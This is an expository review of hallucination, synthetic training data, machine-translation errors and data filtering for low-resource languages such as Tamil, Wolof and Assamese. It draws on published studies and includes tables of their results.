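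The risk is probably greater in low-resource languages, though this is an inference. More training passes let more damage build up. A fact that the model knows in English may also be unknown to it in Tamil, so a translated set of instructions would contain more unknown facts than the original. Developers can check by asking the model the training questions in Tamil before training. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes sorting the claims in training answers into known and unknown and changing the answers to match, which reduced hallucinations without harming general ability. Developers can also set aside a few hundred facts that the model knows in Tamil and stop training if accuracy on them starts to fall.

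### The case against going through English

Several of these remedies rely on English, and critics object that the answer may not be available in English. Romanou and colleagues' results for commercial models on regional facts support this objection. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 1,064 questions from local sources in 11 languages, to avoid the bias of translated tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 21 models, answered 68% correctly and 30% incorrectly. Retrieval helped only slightly and unevenly.

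Translation can also lose names and concepts. Zheng and colleagues' models misread "Cendol", a dessert, and in one published wrong answer a model confused Singapore's "kampong spirit", a sense of village community, with "kiasu", a competitive attitude. A translator that replaced either term with a general English phrase would make such mistakes more likely. And *x1* (2026) reports mathematics problems that a model solved when reasoning in another language but not when reasoning in English.

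A common objection to reasoning in the local language is that it doesn't supply local knowledge. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) trained a Japanese model to reason in Japanese, and it did worse on tests of Japanese culture than the comparison models. *CultureScope* (2025) reports that longer reasoning doesn't make up for missing cultural knowledge. It also reports that adding too little background information to the prompt can make answers worse, so retrieving one vaguely relevant passage may be worse than retrieving none.

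CCL-XCoT's success with Singaporean culture hardly answers the critics, because so much about Singapore is available in English. Both sides' evidence also comes mostly from languages with plenty of text. It supports the fairly limited conclusion that English is a good default for skills and internationally known facts, while questions about local matters need to be asked in the local language as well. Keeping names in their original spelling beside the translation takes almost no extra effort and avoids some of the losses. If the English and local-language answers disagree and retrieval doesn't settle the matter, the system should abstain.

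### Which remedy to try first

The table covers the causes that the ten-attempt test distinguishes, plus misreading. A tester can confirm misreading by having a speaker of the language translate the question.

| Diagnosed cause | First remedy to try | Result that shows it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the question | Translate the question and any documents into English | Accuracy stays well below that with a speaker's translation |
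| Never learned the fact | Retrieve documents in both languages | Answers stay wrong with the right passage in the prompt, or the search rarely finds one |
| Fact tied to English | Reason and answer in English first, keeping names in their original spelling | The English draft is wrong as often as the direct answer |
| Unstable answers | Take a majority vote over about ten answers | The vote is no more accurate than a single answer |
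| Answer written wrongly | Answer in English, then translate using a checked list of names | The English answer is right but speakers still reject the translation |

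## Generating training data in a low-resource language

Developers use model-generated data because the text they need mostly doesn't exist. Pretraining takes billions of tokens, and instruction tuning takes thousands of requests with good answers, which very few people have written in Wolof or Tajik. A model can produce both kinds of text by translating from a high-resource language, writing directly in the target language, or turning native speakers' documents into questions and answers. Translation is the best supported by evidence and suits skills such as arithmetic. Native speakers' documents are a safer source of local facts, and the quality of direct writing depends on how well the generating model knows the language. All three methods add errors, and in a language with little native text, the faulty text can soon equal the native text in volume.

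### Translating text from English

In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) compared translated pretraining text with native text. They translated English web pages, books and Wikipedia articles into Indonesian and Tamil one sentence at a time, then reassembled the documents. They trained small GPT-2 models (124 to 774 million parameters) on the translations, then continued training some of them on native text. The table gives scores for the largest models. In the grammar test, a model must prefer the correct sentence in a pair, so guessing scores 50. In the inference test, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

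| Language | Training tokens | Grammar | Sentiment | Inference | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 4.3 billion native | 57.4 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 billion translated | 49.7 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 |
| Indonesian | 2.9 billion translated, then 1.0 billion native | 54.5 | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 |
| Tamil | 5.0 billion native | 70.9 | 86.2 | 43.4 | – |
| Tamil | 4.8 billion translated | 62.8 | 90.6 | 43.6 | – |
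| Tamil | 4.8 billion translated, then 2.5 billion native | 72.8 | 92.1 | 45.6 | – |

The Indonesian model trained only on translations did no better than chance on grammar. Further training on a billion native tokens partly corrected this, and on sentiment and inference the model then matched or beat one trained on over four times as much native text. It remained 6.4 points behind at recognising toxic text, presumably because translated English contains few of the insults that Indonesians use. In both languages, models trained first on translations also predicted unseen native text better than models trained on the same amount of native text alone.

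The sentiment and inference scores probably overstate the benefit of translation. Velasco and Roque trained every model for these tasks on examples that they had also translated from English, which favours a model already trained on translated text. The best Tamil model was also trained on 7.3 billion tokens in total, against 5.0 billion for the native-only model. Tamil's gain is still striking because its translator scored only 4.6 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian one. BLEU tends to give low scores to languages like Tamil that pack a whole phrase into one word, but 4.6 still suggests a poor translator.

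Velasco and Roque found that simplifying the English before translation made the data worse. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to simplify the text, expecting short sentences to be easier to translate. The simplified text had about a quarter fewer distinct words, and models trained on its translations predicted native text less well. Some of the output wasn't a simplification. For example, when given a fragment about keyboard shortcuts for text boxes, Llama returned a note about how to format its output.

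Translating instructions raises problems that translating ordinary prose doesn't. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) lists three: translated-sounding phrasing, knowledge that doesn't fit the language, and tasks that no longer work after translation. For example, a request for words that rhyme with "light" makes no sense in Hindi if the software translates "light" and the sample answers separately. A Wolof question about American tax forms is grammatical but useless to most people in Senegal. *EuroAlpaca* also warns that ordinary instruction tuning may amplify the translated-sounding phrasing in the trained model.

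Developers have found partial remedies for the flaws of translated training data. For Basque, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes generating English requests by giving a model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The prompt for translating them specified standard Basque, which guards against mixing dialects, and told the model to keep technical terms that have no accepted Basque equivalent. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes comparing several translation systems, choosing Google Translate, and adding native and bilingual sources because the developers considered translated data imperfect. *The Art of Asking* (2025) recommends rewriting translated prompts to make them more natural, harder and more varied, and reports much better results than with plain translations.

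### Writing directly in the target language

Writing examples directly in the target language avoids English sentence structure, but it requires a model that can write the language. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a classifier performs when it is trained on generated examples instead of real ones. Four open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters wrote 100 examples for each category in 11 languages. The researchers trained a small classifier on these examples and tested it on real text. One task was to recognise what someone wants from a virtual assistant.

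| Training examples | English | Telugu | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 95.3 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 91.5 |
| Generated from a description of the category | 92.4 | 81.9 | 71.9 | 63.2 |
| The same, with ten real examples in the prompt and a check by the generating model | 93.0 | 86.1 | 80.4 | 77.2 |

The scores are F1 scores averaged over the four generators. With the better prompt, training on generated examples instead of real ones lowered the score by 2.3 points in English and 14.3 in Welsh. Ten real examples per category take little work to collect, and using them together with the check recovered about half of the loss in Welsh. A larger generator did only slightly better. Averaged over all tasks and languages, and with each model's best prompt, the gap to real data was 6.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 5.6 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

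Some of the loss probably has causes other than the language. In sorting sentences by topic, the best generated data lowered the score by 10.8 points in Welsh and 10.6 in English, so the generated sentences probably differed from the test sentences in style or subject. Longer prompts could also lower scores. On Welsh sentiment, adding a description of each category to the prompt reduced the score from 54.4 to 37.2, not far above the 33 or so that a classifier would score on a balanced set by giving every text the same label. But real data reached only 58.8 on that test, so the test is weak evidence about Welsh either way.

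The generated text also doesn't have to be very good for these uses. A slightly odd Welsh sentence about setting an alarm can still teach a classifier to recognise requests for alarms, but a chatbot trained on a million such sentences would learn to write oddly. *InstructLR* (2025) lists errors, unnatural phrasing and cultural mistakes as typical faults of generated instructions. *TopXGen* (2025), which generates training data for translation systems, says one of its limitations is that it needs a model that already understands the language fairly well. This is a serious restriction, since Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found the Amharic and Hausa written by GPT-4 and Gemini too poor to use. Newer models are better, but a builder should have speakers read some output before generating millions of examples.

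Whether generating training data directly in the target language is worth the cost can depend on which model generates it. In a Tagalog experiment in *Polyglot Teachers* (2026), a model trained on examples from GPT-4o mini did about as well as one trained on public Tagalog data, differing by 0.43 percentage points. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual open model, improved the result slightly. Some of the public data may also be model-generated, so the experiment is not a clean comparison between model-generated and human-written data.

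### Building on native speakers' documents

The third route starts from a document in the target language. A model reads a passage, writes a question that the passage answers, and then writes the answer. The passage supplies the facts, so the model is less likely to invent them.

*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent synthetic dataset with a measured effect. It contains 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. About three quarters are reasoning examples, which the researchers translated from English with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model because arithmetic and logic are much the same everywhere. For the rest, they used a large Qwen model to write questions, dialogues and summaries based on Wikipedia pages in each language. To find local material, they followed Wikipedia's categories on Indian culture down two or three levels and sampled 26,800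 items on subjects such as festivals, food and architecture.

They then trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 14B, on UPDESH and, for comparison, on three older multilingual instruction sets. The Llama model trained on UPDESH scored highest on 7 of 12 tests and the Phi model on 8 of 12. The advantage was clearest in translation and summarisation, while scores on multiple-choice questions were close. UPDESH also helped with translation in 16 languages absent from the data, including Santali. However, the Llama model averaged only 24.9 out of 100 across these languages on a measure of character overlap, so most of those translations were probably poor.

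Chitale and colleagues conclude that grounding in local documents is essential. Their comparison of UPDESH with older datasets can't establish that by itself, because they also used much stronger models for translation and writing. Their more specific tests, on parts of the dataset and on cultural questions, are better evidence.

Wrong-language output was the most visible fault. A filter for wrong-language and heavily repetitive text removed under 2% of most types of example but 17% of the translations from English. Assamese had the highest losses because the model often wrote Bengali instead, a related language with nearly the same script and far more text. Other languages must have lost translations too, because the filter removed about 39,000 in total and the researchers had made only about 16,400 for each language.

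For the Tajik chatbot *Soro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples in the style of a teacher, based on passages from Tajik school textbooks, Wikipedia, vocabulary references and material on national history. Native speakers checked several hundred of the examples. Textbooks are a good source for a small language because editors have already checked the facts and grammar. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes a much larger dataset, with 540 billion generated tokens in ten Indian languages. Combining Indian-language documents with English instructions produced better text, probably because the generating models follow instructions more reliably in English.

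### Comparing the routes in the same language

Few researchers have tried more than one method of generating data in the same language. In *Can LLM Generate Culturally Relevant Commonsense QA Data?*, Putri, Haznitrama and colleagues (2024) used models and human writers to create about 4,500 common-sense questions each in Indonesian and Sundanese. Automatically adapting an English dataset worked less well for Sundanese. GPT-4 Turbo could write adequate questions directly in both languages, but the human writers' questions had more cultural depth. The Sundanese set also had more fluency errors.

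*Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares human-written, translated and model-written data in Javanese and Sundanese. According to Anikina and colleagues, model-written data could train a better classifier than machine-translated data did. This is consistent with Putri and colleagues' point that translation is weak where the task depends on culture. It doesn't conflict with the good results for translated text in Tamil, which came from tests of sentiment and logic.

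A builder can translate mathematics and reasoning examples, and use native documents for history, law, food and anything else that a local reader would know. Having the generator write directly in the target language suits everyday conversation if it writes that language well, but this is the riskiest source of facts. If the generator invents the founding date of a Sundanese school, the error becomes a training example. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments suggest that learning unfamiliar facts during instruction tuning can also impair a model's recall of facts it learned earlier.

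### Hallucination in machine translation

Translated data can contain invented facts too, because a translator sometimes produces text with little or no connection to the source. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues define a hallucination as a translation containing information completely unrelated to the input, and an omission as one that leaves out some of the input. Omissions are easy to miss in training data because the translation can still be fluent. For example, a Hausa sentence about a drug dose can read well even if the translator dropped the word "not" from the original.

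*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) found that hallucination in translation systems of that time depended strongly on a language's resources. The study tested M2M, a family of models built only for translation, on 64 directions between English and other languages. The largest model hallucinated on an average of 11.2% of sentences for low-resource languages, 0.03% for mid-resource languages and none for high-resource languages. The median for low-resource languages was only 2.2%, so a few languages with very high rates account for most of the average. Hallucinations in this group were more often fluent text detached from the source, whereas those in the other groups were mostly a repeated phrase.

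Two of their findings matter especially for training data. Hallucinations were more common when translating out of English, the direction a builder normally needs. For the smallest M2M model, the rate was 6.2% out of English and 1.8% into it. The same type of error can also pass from one model to another. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact matches for such toxic output in the web data behind the model's training set. A smaller model that learned from the largest M2M produced the same toxic sentences.

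Switching to another M2M model often fixed repetition but seldom fixed output that was detached from the source text, because all of these models were trained on the same data. Translators from outside the M2M family did better. A second translator is therefore a more useful check if it was built by a different developer and trained on different text.

General-purpose language models fail in other ways. In the same study, ChatGPT sometimes answered in the wrong language, added text, or explained that it couldn't translate the sentence. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and Tianjin University, divides such failures into instruction detachment, where the model leaves the text untranslated or writes in the wrong language, and source detachment, where it adds information or repeats itself. For example, one model translating a remark about getting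 a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs added in Chinese that the speaker had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. The scheme has no category for omissions, so anyone who uses it has to check for those separately.

The researchers had four commercial models translate about 4 million English sentences and used other models and professional linguists to find the hallucinations. This produced a test of 5,435 items, on which 17 models hallucinated between 33% and 84% of the time. Users would see far lower rates, because the test contains only items on which some model had already failed. The 5,435 items represent about one in 3,000 of the roughly 16 million original translations. The hallucination rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at around 0.24%, lowest for those between 100 and 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. It therefore makes sense to translate headings and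 short labels together with the surrounding text, and to split long documents into passages.

All 11 target languages in this test have plenty of text, so the rate of one in 3,000 can't be assumed to hold for Wolof or Kashmiri. The invented medical translations into Dinka and Kanuri are a more relevant warning. The confusion between similar languages probably does carry over to low-resource languages. Models in the Alibaba test wrote Spanish instead of Portuguese and Chinese instead of Japanese, much as the model behind UPDESH wrote Bengali instead of Assamese. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), a dataset unrelated to the HAT score, provides more material for studying these errors. Professional translators marked the hallucinated words in its 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs.

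### Machine translation on Wikipedia and the web

Machine-translated text enters the training data of later models when people publish it and crawlers collect it. Wikipedia is a likely route because dataset builders tend to trust it and it makes up a large part of the available text in some small languages. In January 2019, Wikipedia added Google's neural translation system to its translation tool in more than 100 language editions at once.

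In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran every non-English edition through filters that dataset builders normally reserve for messy web pages. The filters removed a large share of the text, including articles in the wrong language or script, repeated templates, empty placeholder articles and a lot of bot-written content. This weakens the third route to training data. A model that builds questions around a badly translated Wikipedia page will reproduce the page's errors in fluent new text, and people will be less likely to suspect them because the source is labelled a "native document".

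The Greenlandic Wikipedia is the clearest case of failure. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlanders contributed to the edition in two decades. Other people added text from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense. The one active administrator, who had studied the language academically, spent time finding and deleting this text. The edition was proposed for closure because it could misrepresent Greenlandic and had no community to look after it. Under the proposal, any remaining content would move to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the episode as part of a wider pattern in which the language loses ground to Danish and English.

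Larger communities can set rules and enforce them. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes a dispute over the Open Knowledge Association, which pays translators $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week. It expects them to produce 5 to 20 articles a week, using machine translation to speed up the work. Wikipedia editors decided against banning all of these translators, but they will block any who add content that sources don't support after four warnings for doing so within six months. They may also delete a blocked translator's articles unless another editor takes responsibility for them.

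English Wikipedia has since banned AI-generated articles but still allows machine translation, according to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. The editor must know the source language well enough to confirm the translation, remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources. This rule is reasonable for an edition with thousands of bilingual editors, but an edition with a single active administrator can't enforce it for long.

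The evidence for each step of this cycle is stronger than the evidence for the cycle as a whole. Guerreiro and colleagues traced particular errors from the web into a translator, and editors have found translators' errors on Wikipedia, but it is hard to tell how many errors in today's models came from earlier models. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang et al. (2026) estimate that language models have influenced about 1% of the text in certain categories of articles. They also point out that translation tests often use Wikipedia text. If a model helped write the reference sentences, similar models may score too well, and a builder could choose the wrong translator.

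### Training repeatedly on model output

If each new model trains mainly on the previous one's output, quality falls with each generation, a process called model collapse. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) describes how errors usually accumulate, the model predicts human text less well, and its output becomes less varied. The speed of the decline depends heavily on the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing each next word.

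Loss of rare words shows why small languages are more exposed. If a word makes up a share p of all tokens, the chance that a random sample of N tokens doesn't contain it is

(1 − p)^N

A word that occurs on average once in a million tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of one million tokens, and a less than 0.01% chance of being absent from a sample of ten million. A generator that writes a million tokens of Kashmiri would miss more than a third of such words, even if it imitated Kashmiri perfectly. A later model trained only on that sample couldn't learn them. Keeping the native text in the training data prevents this loss, because its rare words stay available to every generation of models.

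There is little direct evidence for low-resource languages. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, reports a preliminary test that added 5,000 generated samples per language to the data, and the low-resource languages shifted most. The paper also cautions that a multilingual model may not collapse the way freely generating models do, because people usually tell it which language to write in.

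A small corpus can suffer in a single generation, simply because generated text outweighs native text. Suppose a builder has 50 million native tokens and adds 500 million generated ones, of which 10% are faulty. The corpus then contains 50 million faulty tokens, as many as there are native ones. In general, faulty and native text are equal when

share of generated text that is faulty = native tokens ÷ generated tokens

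Velasco and Roque's Tamil experiment used 2.5 billion native tokens and 4.8 billion translated ones, so 52% of the translated text would have to be faulty for there to be as much faulty text as native text. That may help explain why even a poor translator helped somewhat. The Indian government's corpus has about 40 times as much synthetic Assamese text as verified text, so the faulty text would equal the verified text if 2.5% of the synthetic text were faulty.

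Equal numbers of native and faulty tokens don't necessarily have equal influence. Scattered errors partly cancel out, but if a translator makes the same mistake every time, the model learns it as consistently as it learns the correct form from native text. Subject matter also affects influence. If most of the native text is scripture, the faulty tokens may include nearly everything the model reads about medicine. Training on the native text four times would give the model four native tokens for every faulty one. Cutting the faulty share from 10% to 2% would give it five, and would also remove errors that repetition leaves in place.

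## Filtering the generated data

How much a filter helps depends on the share of bad items it catches and the share of good items it wrongly discards. Suppose a builder has 100,000 generated items, 20% of them bad, and can filter them with one of two judges.

| Filter | Bad items left | Good items left | Share of bad items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% |
| Catches 90% of bad items, discards 5% of good ones | 2,000 | 76,000 | 2.6% |
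| Catches 60% of bad items, discards 15% of good ones | 8,000 | 68,000 | 10.5% |

The weaker judge discards more items (24,000 against 22,000), yet the share of bad items among those it keeps is four times as high. The same model can easily be the stronger judge in English and the weaker one in Wolof. Dataset builders usually start with the filters that need the fewest resources, so that the more demanding ones have fewer items to process.

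### Language, script, length and repetition

Language identification compares the letter sequences in a text with those typical of each language and returns the most likely language. It catches output in the wrong language but does not detect false or clumsy text in the right one. Its accuracy drops sharply outside clean text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GlotLID, which had the widest coverage of the eight identifiers they tested, had an F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on web text that speakers had labelled. The two tests cover different sets of languages, which may explain part of the drop.

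Large language models are no better than GlotLID at identifying languages. On African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID 90.6, although GlotLID had an advantage because much of its training text, like some of the test text, comes from Bibles. On 76 more common languages, their scores were close, at 91.8 and 93.5. Very short texts and closely related varieties are even harder to identify, and *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) points out that they often have no single correct label.

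Language identifiers are more useful on generated text than on crawled text. *ConLID* (2025) explains that nearly every page in a web crawl is in a language other than the target, so even a low false-positive rate heavily contaminates the data. If 10,000 of a billion crawled pages are in Kashmiri, an identifier that wrongly labels 0.01% of the others as Kashmiri will add about 100,000 false pages. Generated text is mostly in the target language already, because the model was asked for it. If 10,000 of 100,000 generated items are in the wrong language and the identifier wrongly accepts 5% of those, only 500 get through.

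Wrong-language text is harder to detect when the generator drifts into a close relative of the target language, since the language identifier may confuse the same two languages. In *BhashaKritika*, the language check flagged an average of 7.6% of the generated text, and over 10% in Gujarati and Hindi. Often the model had written Marathi or Sanskrit instead of Hindi. In one case it wrote Telugu instead of Gujarati when the source article mentioned the government of Telangana, where people speak Telugu. These rates are rough, because the paper also reports that all its filters together removed less than 5% of each type of text.

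A script check counts the characters that belong to the expected script. It takes very little compute and catches Tamil letters in a Bengali text, but it can't distinguish Hindi from Marathi, which share a script, and a rule that accepts only Latin letters for Bambara would delete everything written in N'Ko. Length limits catch answers that stop halfway or ramble. *BhashaKritika* kept texts of 100 to 2,500 words, which removed 2.3%. Such limits need to be lower for languages like Amharic, which needs fewer words for the same content. For translations, length relative to the source is more informative, because an unusually short translation is probably missing something.

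To find near-duplicates, software divides the number of word sequences two texts share by the total number of distinct sequences across the two. If each text has 50 sequences and they share 40, the overlap is 40 ÷ 60, or 67%. This catches copied templates but misses paraphrases of the same false claim. Inconsistent spelling, which is common in languages with no settled standard, can also hide duplicates. Repetition within a text was rare in *BhashaKritika*, at 0.3%.

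Format checks can remove far more. *Does Synthetic Data Help Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages?* (2025) describes generating sentences in which the names of people and places are marked. About 97% of GPT-4's examples were usable, compared with 59% of Llama 3.1's and 12% of Aya Expanse's. A cheaper model can therefore cost more per usable example.

### Fluency scores and quality classifiers

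A perplexity filter uses a small statistical model of good text to measure how surprising each word is. The filter in *BhashaKritika* scored each word using only the four before it. It catches garbled sentences but not fluent falsehoods. It also flagged more than 10% of the Tamil and Bengali text, partly because English names and nouns looked improbable. In a language whose native text is mostly scripture, ordinary sentences about banking would probably look improbable too.

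A quality classifier learns from examples that someone has already graded. *BhashaKritika*'s classifier was 98.9% accurate when tested against grades from Gemini 1.5 Flash. This shows that the classifier closely matches Gemini's grades, but not whether a Malayalam speaker would agree with them.

Hardly anyone has graded the quality of web pages in small languages, so Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, transferred the grades from English. They translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with existing English classifiers, one of which rates educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. The translation took about 750 hours on high-end graphics processors, but the finished classifier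 takes little compute to run.

The researchers kept the top 10% of pages in each language and trained models on them. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered pages averaged 41.4% on a set of tests, compared with 38.5% for unfiltered pages and 41.2% for the best earlier filter, which needed examples of good text in each language. For 8-billion-parameter models, filtering affected only the last phase of training, and the gain over unfiltered pages was about half a point.

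The classifier gave lower scores to languages missing from its training data, though it still ranked encyclopedia-style articles above ordinary web pages. A single cut-off for all languages would therefore discard too much text in the rarest ones. Keeping the top-scoring share of each language avoids this. However, a Qwen model wrote the encyclopedia-style articles, so the test shows that the classifier gives high scores to formal, model-written text. This is a problem for filtering generated data, because an article with an invented founding date would probably score as well as an accurate one.

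### Comparing a translation with its source

The simplest comparison turns the source and the translation into vectors and measures how close they are. It catches translations that have nothing to do with the source. But a missing "not" or a changed number barely changes the vector, so translations with those errors usually pass.

In some languages the vectors are too similar to be useful. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports that texts within each of these two West African languages had similarities above 0.99, so good and bad translations looked almost identical. The paper compared texts in the same language, and similarity to an English source may work better. Vectors can also be unreliable for finding duplicates, since nearly every Hausa text would count as one.

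Quality estimation goes further by using a model trained on translations that people have graded. The model reads a source text and its translation and predicts the grade a person would give. In *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 such grades and used them to train an estimator for African languages, also called SSA-COMET. The grades cover how well each translation preserves the meaning but not how natural it sounds. The table gives the rank correlation between speakers' grades and the predictions of three estimators. The first column shows how well two speakers agreed on 300 translations they both graded.

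| Language | Two speakers | MetricX-24 | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Hausa | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Yoruba | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Kikuyu | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Wolof | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The low figures for Hausa and Emakhuwa have different explanations. In Hausa, the estimators do nearly as well as a second speaker, so the low figure is mostly due to disagreement between speakers. SSA-COMET does far worse than the speakers in Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that was absent from its underlying model's training text. All the correlations are probably a little high, because Li and colleagues removed translations when the speaker's grade differed sharply from the score for overlap with a human translation.

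A correlation can be converted roughly into the terms of the worked example if true quality and the estimator's scores both follow bell curves, the worst 20% of translations are bad, and the builder discards the 20% with the lowest scores. With a correlation of 0.7, the filter catches about 56% of the bad translations, and 11% of the translations it keeps are bad. That share rises to 14% with a correlation of 0.5 and to 17% with 0.24, SSA-COMET's figure for Emakhuwa. Even the best results in the table therefore resemble the weaker of the two judges.

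Evidence is mixed on whether a general language model or a trained estimator is the better choice. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that language models often do worse in low-resource languages, but Gemini had the highest average rank correlation in Li and colleagues' test. Gemini's prompt included five graded examples. Language models did much worse without such examples, so a builder who uses one to filter data needs at least a few grades from speakers. Asking the models to list errors before giving a grade also made the grades worse.

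Trained metrics don't always need graded translations in the target language. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that metrics with no graded Esperanto in their training data still agreed well with human judgments. Esperanto's mostly European vocabulary probably helped, and Emakhuwa lacks that advantage.

Estimators can also give too high a score to fluent text that is off topic or in the wrong language. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) recommends comparing the estimator's score with chrF, which counts the character sequences a translation shares with a human one. A high estimator score with a low chrF suggests this fault. Because chrF needs human translations, a builder can use it only to test the estimator on a sample.

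Scores are hard to compare between languages. According to *IndicQE-APE* (2026), estimators score some Indian languages systematically higher or lower than others, and the estimator that ranked translations best within a language was the worst of three at comparing languages. Gritta, Lambert and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* by comparing each score with those of human translations in the same direction:

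z = 0.6745 × (score − median human score) ÷ median distance of human scores from that median

If human translations into Wolof have a median score of 0.60 and a median distance from that score of 0.05, a machine translation that scores 0.65 has a z of 0.67. About a quarter of the human translations score higher. Gritta and colleagues averaged z over three estimators and discarded everything whose average was below a chosen value.

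### Checking claims and comparing several generations

When a model has written text from a document, software can split the text into claims and ask another model whether the document supports each one. This is the only filter in the sequence aimed directly at invented facts. It misses errors already in the document, such as those in a badly translated Wikipedia page, and it can't check text that has no source. Ralethe and Buys's South African test showed that models are much better at checking claims against a document than at checking them from memory.

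Dataset builders often don't check generated text against the document it was based on. More than 80% of the text in *BhashaKritika* came from prompts that contained a document, but none of the filters the paper describes compares the output with that document. Checking hundreds of billions of tokens this way would be very expensive, but an instruction dataset of 40,000 examples is small enough to check.

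Another method is to generate each answer several times and keep it only if most versions agree. This suits arithmetic, where a script can compare the final numbers. It catches errors that vary between versions but misses those the model repeats every time. Comparing free-text answers is unreliable, as the detectors based on sampled answers showed in Hindi and Bengali.

A builder can generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one with the highest estimated quality. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes generating two translations of each sentence with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using their scores to select the sentences likely to benefit most, and then sampling 128 translations of each selected sentence. Keeping the highest-scoring translation raises the average quality if the estimator is sound. But the highest-scoring of 128 translations is also the one most likely to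 have a flaw that the estimator overlooks, so a weak estimator does more harm here than in ordinary filtering.

The variant that takes the least compute needs no second model. *Bemba Speech Translation* (2025) filtered sentences in Bemba, a Zambian language, by the probability that the translation model gave its own output, and kept 20,000 of 85,000. The researchers chose the cut-off by reading samples, which matters because a model can give a wrong translation a high probability.

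### Language models as judges

An LLM judge follows grading instructions to grade an item or choose between two. It can in principle catch any kind of fault, including an answer that is true but useless in Senegal. It also usually takes more compute than any other automatic filter, since a large model has to process every item.

Few researchers check how well an LLM judge performs in the language it is grading. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used such judges. Twenty-three compared the judge with people or with labelled answers in at least one language, but some did so only in English and then used the judge to grade other languages. Eight made no comparison, including three that graded text in low-resource languages. The only sub-Saharan African languages covered by the 33 papers were Maasai, Swahili and Yoruba.

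Where researchers did check, judges were less reliable in languages with less text. The review cites one study in which judges agreed with people least in Bengali and Odia, and another in which GPT-4 tended to give higher grades than people when they disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A judge that is too generous in Odia will pass more bad items there at the same cut-off. The review also reports that judges scored about 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for reaching the same verdict on the same content across 25 languages. A judge that is consistent across languages could still disagree with the people who speak them.

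Most of those papers used GPT models from 2023 to 2025, and current models are probably better judges in Bengali. For Wolof, Li and colleagues' correlation of 0.74 is encouraging, but it covers only whether a translation keeps the meaning, not whether an answer sounds natural or suits local customs. The review cites evidence that models agree less with people about culturally specific answers.

### When the filter has the same gaps as the generator

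All these accuracy figures assume that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the generator's, which is often untrue in a low-resource language. If a generator uses the wrong Wolof word for a disease because the right one was rare in its training text, a filter trained on similar text probably won't flag it. The filter then misses the generator's typical errors, even if it catches rarer ones.

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a builder runs the 76,000 items that the weaker judge accepted past another judge of the same quality. If the two make mistakes independently, the second catches 60% of the remaining 8,000 bad items and discards 15% of the good ones, which leaves 3,200 bad and 57,800 good, or 5.2% bad. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it accepts all 76,000, and 10.5% of them are still bad. The builder might then take the judges' full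 agreement as proof that the items are good.

In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges can prefer machine-translated text to text written by a person. They gave judges 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. One text in each pair was written by a person, and software had translated the other into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how often the judge preferred the machine's version, counting only pairs where its choice stayed the same. GPT-4o showed little of this bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. Judges tended to prefer text that was easier to predict from its English translation and whose internal representation was closer to English.

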